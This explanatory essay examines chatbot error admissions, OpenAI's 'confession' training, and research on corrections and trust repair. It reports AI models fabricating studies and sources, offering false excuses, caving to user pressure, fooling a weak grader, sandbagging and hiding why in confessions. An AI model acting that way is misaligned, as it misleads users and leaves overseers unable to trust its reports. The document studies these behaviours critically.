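Models often have information about their own errors that doesn't appear in the conversation. Steyvers and colleagues found this information in the probabilities a model assigns to its words. Tran recounts that Kadavath and colleagues (2022) showed models their own proposed answers, asked whether each was true or false, and measured the probability the models gave to "true". For large models, these probabilities matched actual accuracy fairly well on many tasks. Others have trained simple programs to predict from a model's internal activity whether a statement is true. Orgad and colleagues found that a model may encode the right answer while writing a wrong one.

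Tran's results suggest how such knowledge can get lost in a conversation. When a user persuaded the model Qwen2.5-7B to switch from a right answer to a wrong one, the probability it gave to its answer being true fell by an average of 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model had apparently adopted an answer that it rated as almost certainly false when asked separately. Its stated confidence followed a different pattern, falling as the conversation went on even when accuracy was level or rising.

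These signals have limits. Lee's best predictors of whether a first answer was right would rank a right answer above a wrong one 81% of the time (a d′ of about 1.2), compared with 50% by chance. Yet using them to decide when to make the model stubborn improved accuracy by at most one percentage point. When Tran let the model decline to answer, it declined on 94% of the questions where it would otherwise have made a stubborn error, but also on 62% of those it would otherwise have got right.

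A user can imitate the separate question by opening a new chat and asking whether a statement is true, without revealing who made it or which answer they hope for. This removes the pressure of the earlier conversation, but the answer still comes from the same model, so it isn't an independent check.

### Why the explanation may be invented too

When a model admits a mistake, users often ask how it happened. The model can easily produce a plausible explanation, whether or not it is accurate.

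*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six leading models to pick out the answer written by a teenager. After most sessions, the researchers told the model the truth and asked it to explain its reasoning. Models blamed the text or the set-up in only 4 of 603 sessions. Their explanations were often fluent self-criticism. DeepSeek V4 used some form of the word "stereotype" in 68 of its 114 sessions, for instance to explain that it had treated enthusiasm about sport or a slip in grammar as a sign of youth.

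The model that described this bias most readily was also the least accurate and the most confident when it judged the answers without help. This is evidence that a good description of a bias doesn't come with better judgement. The result doesn't show that the model failed to learn from its admissions, because each session started afresh. The paper recommends reading such explanations as plausible text, not as a record of how the model reached its answer.

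When a model explains its error, it may have some access to what went wrong, because it can still draw on internal activity from its earlier reply in the same conversation. But ordinary training doesn't reward explanations for matching that activity. The people who rate explanations can't see the activity. They can judge only whether an explanation sounds reasonable, and most would accept "I mixed it up with research on paracetamol" whether or not it was true.

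### Training a model to confess

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to reward accurate admissions directly. After answering, the model writes a separate report, called a confession, that lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes anything uncertain. A second model scores the confession for honesty and completeness. That score doesn't affect the reward for the original answer, so the model isn't penalized for reporting that it cheated.

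For example, a user asked for a letter in which the sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" and "(18)" after its sentences, but the counts were wrong. In its confession, it reported that it had not met the requirement.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and gave it tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, including hallucination. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of all cases. The share of violations it failed to confess depends on how often it misbehaved. That share would be about 9% if it misbehaved in half the cases, and 44% if it misbehaved in a tenth. OpenAI also describes false confessions, but its announcement gives no average rate for them. By Bayes' rule, a user would need the rates of both missed and false confessions to work out how likely a confession is to be true.

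The method relies on honesty being easier than a convincing lie. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model with a 10% chance of solving a programming problem and a 50% chance of fooling the program that grades it. The model's answer is more likely to be rewarded if it cheats. When the model then confesses, honesty is more likely to be rewarded, because the model can point to how it cheated and the confession's grader can easily confirm it.

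In one experiment that supports this, OpenAI deliberately used a weak model, which was bad at counting words, to grade both the answers and the confessions. The model being trained learned to fool the grader with its answers, but its confessions became more accurate during training, until it confessed to nearly all its violations.

The follow-up by Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. When the model had behaved well, the training made little difference, since the model rarely accused itself wrongly even before it. When the model had behaved badly, it was more likely after training to state plainly that it had failed. It did worse on one test, which concerned deliberately giving wrong answers to avoid looking too capable. In most of the apparent misses on that test, it admitted giving wrong answers but did not admit why.

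In *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance*, a critic on the forum LessWrong accepts that honesty is probably easier for models today but doubts that this will last. A confession of a specific fault is easy to check, but a claim that there was no serious fault can be as hard to check as the answer itself. A more capable model might learn when it can falsely make that claim without being caught.

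#### Why hallucinations are a hard case

According to OpenAI, nearly all the missed confessions occurred when the model was confused by the instructions or didn't recognise that it had made a mistake. Many hallucinations are mistakes that the model doesn't recognise. For example, if a model has learned a false claim about ibuprofen from its training text, an honest report will repeat the claim.

Confessions should work better for false claims about the model's own conduct, such as "I checked the current prescribing guidance", than for false claims about drug interactions, because the conversation usually shows whether the model opened any pages. The model could also confess that it had supplied a trial's date and number of patients without any source. That would help the patient even if the model didn't know whether ibuprofen was safe. The same training might have helped Brooks, since ChatGPT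 had no tool for reporting conversations to OpenAI.

Ordinary users don't get these reports in the chat. The developer requests one through a system message, which users normally don't see. OpenAI presents the method as a small-scale proof of concept for monitoring models, and hopes its models will eventually follow the Model Spec, its published rules of behaviour, and report truthfully on what they have done. When the warfarin patient asks "Did you make that up?", the model replies within the ordinary conversation, and the training that shapes its reply also rewards being helpful and agreeable.

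## What users believe and trust after an admission

In the best case, before the warfarin patient takes any ibuprofen, the chatbot admits that it made up the 2019 trial and adds that ibuprofen does raise the risk of bleeding. The patient still has to stop believing that the two drugs are safe together. And because the knee still hurts, the patient will probably ask the same chatbot what to take instead, and must decide how far to trust the answer.

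### Why a withdrawn claim keeps its influence

Psychologists have often studied retracted claims with a story about a warehouse fire. In the original experiment, which Wilkes and Leatherbarrow published in 1988, people read a series of reports on the investigation. They first read that there were paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and later that the closet had been empty. In studies of this kind, people remember the correction when asked about it directly. But when Wilkes and Leatherbarrow's readers had to draw conclusions about the fire, they mentioned the paint and gas more often than people who had never read about them. Psychologists use the term "continued influence effect" for cases where a false claim still affects people's reasoning after it has been retracted.

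Johnson and Seifert (1992), in *Memory and Discredited Information*, tested whether a quicker correction would help. Their 64 students read 13 messages about the fire. Two of the three groups read about the paint and gas in the fifth message. One of these groups read the correction in the sixth message, and the other read it in the twelfth. The third group read from the start that the closet was empty. Later, the students answered questions such as what could have caused the explosions and why an insurer might refuse to pay.

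Students who read the correction immediately relied on the false message about paint and gas as much as those who read it late. They'd had almost no time to draw conclusions from the message before it was corrected, so failing to revise old conclusions can't fully explain the effect. Some students must have gone back to the false message when they needed an explanation. A chatbot's admission might likewise leave part of a false belief in place, even if it comes promptly.

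Two meta-analyses found that a false claim still influences people after it is corrected, but their estimates of the remaining effect differ by a factor of seven to ten. *A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2019) pooled 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found a correlation of 0.05, or about a tenth of a standard deviation. *Debunking* pooled 52 samples with 6,878 participants and put the effect at 0.75 to 1.06 standard deviations.

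Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections work better when they come from the source of the false claim, which favours a chatbot's own admission. They also found that corrections work less well after a delay, when the source seemed credible, or when people had met the claim several times. According to *Debunking*, false beliefs also persist more when people have thought of their own reasons for them, as when someone has spent weeks helping a chatbot find reasons to believe their colleagues are plotting against them.

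#### The gap that a retraction leaves

One explanation of the effect is that people build a mental picture of what happened and why, which psychologists call a situation model. Removing a false cause leaves the picture incomplete, and people may prefer a complete but wrong picture to an incomplete one. Suppose a chatbot tells a woman that her sister has stopped calling out of jealousy, then admits that it had no basis for this. Jealousy is still the only explanation the woman has for her sister's silence.

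A retraction that supplies another cause fills the gap left by the original one. In experiments, this usually weakens the continued influence effect but doesn't always eliminate it. If the chatbot makes up the new cause too, the replacement may help users stop believing the first fabrication while making them more likely to believe the second. No experiment described here tests this.

In *The continued influence effect and situation models* (Schaper and Bayen, 2026), 435 people read a fictitious news report containing a claim and its retraction. The claim and the retraction each came from either a credible journalist or a less credible blogger. The claim had more lasting influence when the journalist made it, and the retraction reduced that influence more when the journalist issued it. The two effects were about equally strong in the team's earlier experiments. A chatbot makes both the claim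 and the retraction, so a user who trusts it may believe its fabrications more firmly but also give them up more readily when it retracts them.

Learning how credible the sources were only after reading their statements did not change how much the false claim influenced people. This suggests that finding out later that a chatbot is unreliable may do little to undo a belief it has already created. Spearing and colleagues cite a related experiment in which corrections worked equally well whether they attributed the false claim to deliberate deception or to an honest error. A chatbot that calls itself "careless and dishonest", as ChatGPT did to Guinzburg, may therefore correct the false belief no better than if it had called the fabrication a mistake.

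An admission seems more useful when it repeats the false claim it withdraws. In *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction*, which tracked readers' eye movements, retractions had more effect when they explicitly reminded people of the original claim. On this evidence, "There was no 2019 trial showing that ibuprofen is safe with warfarin" should work better than "Sorry for the confusion". Warning people beforehand about the continued influence effect also helps, but in *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010) even a detailed warning did not eliminate it.

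Beliefs about people may be easier to correct. *Did he or didn't he?* reports three experiments in which participants read a damaging false claim about someone and then its retraction. One experiment found that the claim still slightly influenced their impression of the person, and the other two found no such influence. This is mildly encouraging for the woman with the silent sister, though she has known her sister for years and may have old grievances that fit the chatbot's story.

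### How far this has been tested with AI

These experiments used written reports, not conversations in which a chatbot took back its own claim. Spearing and colleagues came closer by testing a ChatGPT article full of fabrications. A short note from fact-checkers reduced the article's influence, but people who read the note still agreed with the article's conclusions significantly more than the control group did.

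The published test statistics allow an estimate of how much influence remained. When groups are about the same size, the difference between two averages is roughly proportional to the square root of the *F* statistic for comparing them. *F* was 37.51 for the control group against readers of the uncorrected article, and 12.05 for the control group against readers who also saw the note. The share of the article's influence that survived the note was therefore about

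√12.05 ÷ √37.51 ≈ 57%

For people who also read the long passage about AI beforehand, the same calculation gives about 24%, which could be due to chance. The note was brief and didn't address every argument in the article, so a more specific correction might have worked better. Unlike an admission, the note also came from someone other than the source of the false claim.

Rani and colleagues describe work by Costello and colleagues in which talking with a chatbot durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. The effect disappeared when the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people without presenting counterevidence. Admitting only "I made that up" may therefore do less to correct a user's belief than also explaining what is true and why. However, the participants already held their conspiracy beliefs before the conversation, so the result may not apply to the warfarin patient,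 whose false belief came from the chatbot.

How long corrections last is also unclear. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) cites research in three countries in which the effects of fact-checks on false beliefs about COVID-19 disappeared within weeks. A patient whose knee pain returns a month later may remember a chatbot's claim about an ibuprofen trial better than the chatbot's retraction of it.

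### When a chatbot corrects itself

In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, Sen and Lee (2026) measured both belief and trust after a chatbot corrected its own false claim. 120 people each talked to a friendly chatbot for about 15 minutes. After some small talk, it made a false health claim, either that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron or that people who can't fall asleep should stay in bed. Participants rated how strongly they believed the claim, then went back to small talk.

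A third of the participants got the correction from a web page, another third from Drew, and the rest from a second chatbot, an expert called Dr. Kerry. Participants then rated their belief in the claim again and judged Drew on a seven-point scale.

| Source of the correction | Fall in belief | Drew's trustworthiness | Drew's expertise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web page | 2.61 | 4.76 | 4.78 |
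| Drew | 2.79 | 5.59 | 5.52 |
| Dr. Kerry | 3.00 | 4.79 | 4.72 |

The differences in belief were small enough to be chance. The differences in Drew's ratings were significant, though with groups this small their size is uncertain. Drew's advantage in trustworthiness over the web page group could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.4 points. (The degrees of freedom also imply that the analysis covered only 102 of the 120 participants.)

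Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction removed the false belief without damaging Drew's credibility. Their data don't quite show this, because nobody rated Drew before the error. Drew may have lost some trust in all three groups, but less when it corrected itself. Being corrected by somebody else, especially an expert with a title, may also have made Drew look worse by comparison. A group in which nobody corrected Drew would have helped separate these possibilities.

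The fall in belief doesn't show that the false claim had stopped influencing participants either. They rated the claim itself, whereas the fire experiments also asked questions that people could answer by relying on the false claim without noticing. A participant could agree that spinach is a poor source of iron and still recommend it to an anaemic friend the next week.

#### The effect of feeling close to the chatbot

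Drew's correction changed people's beliefs more if they had told Drew more about themselves. The correlation was 0.38 when Drew made the correction and close to zero when the web page or Dr. Kerry did. Sen and Lee infer that a bond with a chatbot makes a correction more effective, but only if the chatbot delivers it.

This result is less certain than the difference in trust. The test comparing correlations shows a significant difference between Drew and Dr. Kerry, but the same test would not show one between Drew and the web page. If closeness does make people more receptive to what a chatbot tells them, it presumably also makes them more receptive to its fabrications. One participant in the web page group thought Drew had seemed credible "probably because he was so pleasant".

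### Whether an admission earns trust in the next answer

Sen and Lee see the results as a reason to build chatbots that correct their own errors openly and build rapport with users beforehand. There is a good case for the first recommendation, because the correction reaches the person who read the false claim, and that person may be more willing to ask the chatbot about its other answers. Corrections from other sources also have an advantage. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes an experiment in which 754 participants were more willing to share a correction if it came from a different source than the false claim.

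The trust a chatbot gains from an admission may carry over to its next fabrication. This is an inference, because Sen and Lee ended the experiment before Drew could make another false claim. Still, some participants seem to have reasoned this way. One felt more confident in Drew and trusted its statements more after learning that it could correct misinformation. Another took the correction as a sign that Drew "learns and updates his sources when he is wrong". But Sen and Lee had planned both the error and the correction, so Drew had not learned from its mistake.

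Whether trust returns after an error is a different question from whether it is deserved. Trust in the next answer is deserved to the extent that it matches the chance that the answer is true. Suppose a user thinks a chatbot is equally likely to be a good one that is right 95% of the time or a worse one that is right 80% of the time. The user should expect its next answer to be right with a probability of 87.5%. A false answer is four times as likely to come from the worse chatbot, so after learning of one, the user should think there is an 80% chance of having the worse chatbot. The probability that the next answer is right then falls to

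0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 95% = 83%

This calculation gives the same result whether the user learns about the error from the chatbot or from a web page. If the chatbot's admission is evidence of its honesty, it may justify more confidence that the chatbot will admit its next error. That helps only if the chatbot recognises the error, and it doesn't make the next answer more likely to be true. The user could reasonably trust the chatbot more if it had corrected itself by looking something up and would do so again, but the user would need evidence of this.

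An experiment could test the worry by extending the conversation. After correcting itself, Drew would make new health claims, half of them false, and participants could look up any they doubted. Other groups would see the same claims after a web page had corrected Drew, after an error that nobody corrected, or after no error. If people who saw Drew correct itself accepted more of both the true and the false claims than the other groups did, the admission would have shifted their response bias towards acceptance. If they rejected more false claims but no more true ones, it would have improved their sensitivity. The experiment should also record how often people checked claims, because undeserved trust might show up first as less checking.

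### What else brings trust back

Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024) showed in *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise* that a single message can restore trust in an AI independently of how well it performs. They had 300 people judge a simulated AI's identifications of either shapes or animals. Half of the items were familiar, such as circles or cats, and the rest were obscure or invented, so participants had to rely on the AI for those. The AI was right on 80% of the first ten items, 20% of the next ten and 80% of the last ten.

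Participants' trust in the AI fell by about 0.7 points on a seven-point scale while the AI was performing badly. Before the last ten items, some participants read an apology, a denial, a promise to do better or a notice that the AI's model had been updated, while others read nothing. The AI then improved by the same amount for everyone, but those who read about an update ended up trusting it about 0.7 points more than those who read nothing. The apology ranked second for trust and the denial last.

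The update notice raised trust above its original level, though the AI was only as accurate as it had been at the start. Without any message, trust recovered only partly. If people's original trust was about right, those who saw the notice now trusted the AI too much, and those who saw no message trusted it too little. Every group saw the same improvement, so the notice, along with a six-second pause meant to make the update seem real, must have caused the difference. The experiment therefore doesn't support the conclusion Sen and Lee draw from it, that showing improvement is more persuasive than promising it.

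Promises did worse partly because participants doubted that an AI could make them. The warfarin patient might likewise doubt a chatbot that says "I'll cite only studies I have checked", and might find "My medical database has just been updated" more convincing. A chatbot can produce either sentence even if nothing about it has changed.

Participants also used the AI's answers about familiar items to judge its answers about unfamiliar ones. The odds that they accepted its answer about an unfamiliar item were about 1.6 times as high if it had just been right about a familiar one. This strategy is reasonable if the AI's accuracy on the two kinds of item is correlated, as it was in the experiment. But it would mislead someone who trusts a chatbot about a rare drug combination because it was right about paracetamol.

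#### Excuses

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether accepting blame is the best way to regain trust. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes an experiment by Bai and Chen in which a robot departed from a person's directions. An explanation that blamed something outside the robot repaired trust best, and one that blamed a lack of integrity did worst. According to *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), in other experiments, accepting fault in an apology could restore trust better than denying it, and denials were sometimes worse than no response.

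How human-like the machine is may explain part of the disagreement. Ashktorab and colleagues cite research by Kim and Song in which human-like agents regained more trust when they accepted blame, while machine-like agents regained more when they blamed something else. It isn't obvious which group chatbots belong to. They write like people, but when Ashktorab and colleagues asked participants about chatbots' agency, about two-thirds of the comments described them in mechanical terms.

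An excuse can restore trust whether or not it is true. When ChatGPT told a user that a dead link might "have changed since I last checked", it blamed an outside cause, but it had never checked the link. If such excuses work for chatbots as they did for Bai and Chen's robot, a developer who trained a model to win back users' trust could reward false excuses.

*WSM-Aware HRI* reports that apologies, explanations and promises all become less effective at restoring trust as errors accumulate, and that breaking a promise reduces trust more than an error after a simpler apology. Micky Small kept talking to ChatGPT after its first admission but stopped believing it after the second. This loss of trust gives users some protection against repeated fabrications, but only after they have been misled several times.

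#### Trust after a fabricated source

Ashktorab and colleagues had participants imagine being Alice, a fictional user who asks a chatbot for a source on mindfulness. The chatbot gives her an article that doesn't exist. When she objects, it apologises and gives her a real one. Overall, participants preferred apologies that explained the error, but for this fabrication no type of apology was significantly more popular than the others.

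Users were less willing to trust a chatbot's next answer after it fabricated a source than after it got the time of a booking wrong. This makes sense, because an invented article is a reason to doubt everything the chatbot cites, while a mix-up over time zones is little reason to doubt its other answers.

In every version of the story, however, Alice accepts the second article at once, replying, "Yes, that sounds right. Thank you!" She had caught the first fabrication by looking it up, but there is no sign that she checks the replacement. The researchers had made sure the second article was real, but a user outside the study who did the same as Alice would be relying on the chatbot's apology as evidence that the next source is real.

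### Giving up on a useful chatbot

Trust can also fall too far. In *Mitigative Strategies for Recovering from Large Language Model Trust Violations* (Martell, Baweja and Dreslin, 2025), a Pacific Northwest National Laboratory study, 68 people looked at a language model's answers to 20 trivia questions. The third answer was wrong. As an aid, each participant also received either confidence scores, an explanation of what the system could do, or some control over it through feedback.

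Trust in the model dropped immediately, then recovered quickly at first and more slowly later. It recovered far more slowly than participants' ratings of how reliable the individual answers were. Some participants still distrusted the model at the end despite its later accuracy. If only the third answer was wrong, the model was right 95% of the time, and anyone who stopped using it after that error would have missed 17 correct answers.

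None of the three aids restored trust faster than the others. Every participant received one, so the experiment can't show whether the aids worked better than no aid at all. The experiment also used trivia, which carries no risk. A patient who had nearly taken a dangerous drug would have good reason to be slower to trust again.

Some people say they would give up on a chatbot after a single mistake. One participant in Ashktorab and colleagues' study said they wouldn't be angry about the invented article but would probably not use the chatbot again. About 18% of the comments on that error expressed a complete or lasting loss of trust. When Ryser and colleagues asked people about the effect of hallucinations, 31% described a significant loss of trust, 20% a small one and 49% none. These are self-reports, so some people who described a large loss may have gone on using chatbots much as before.

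How much trust they should have lost depends on what they use a chatbot for. Many survey participants said they trusted it for some purposes and not others. One said they would never trust ChatGPT with important and complex questions, especially on subjects they knew nothing about. That rule would have kept the warfarin patient from acting on the invented trial. But someone who refused even to ask such questions would also miss good advice, and the tenant with a letter due tomorrow might have nothing to send.
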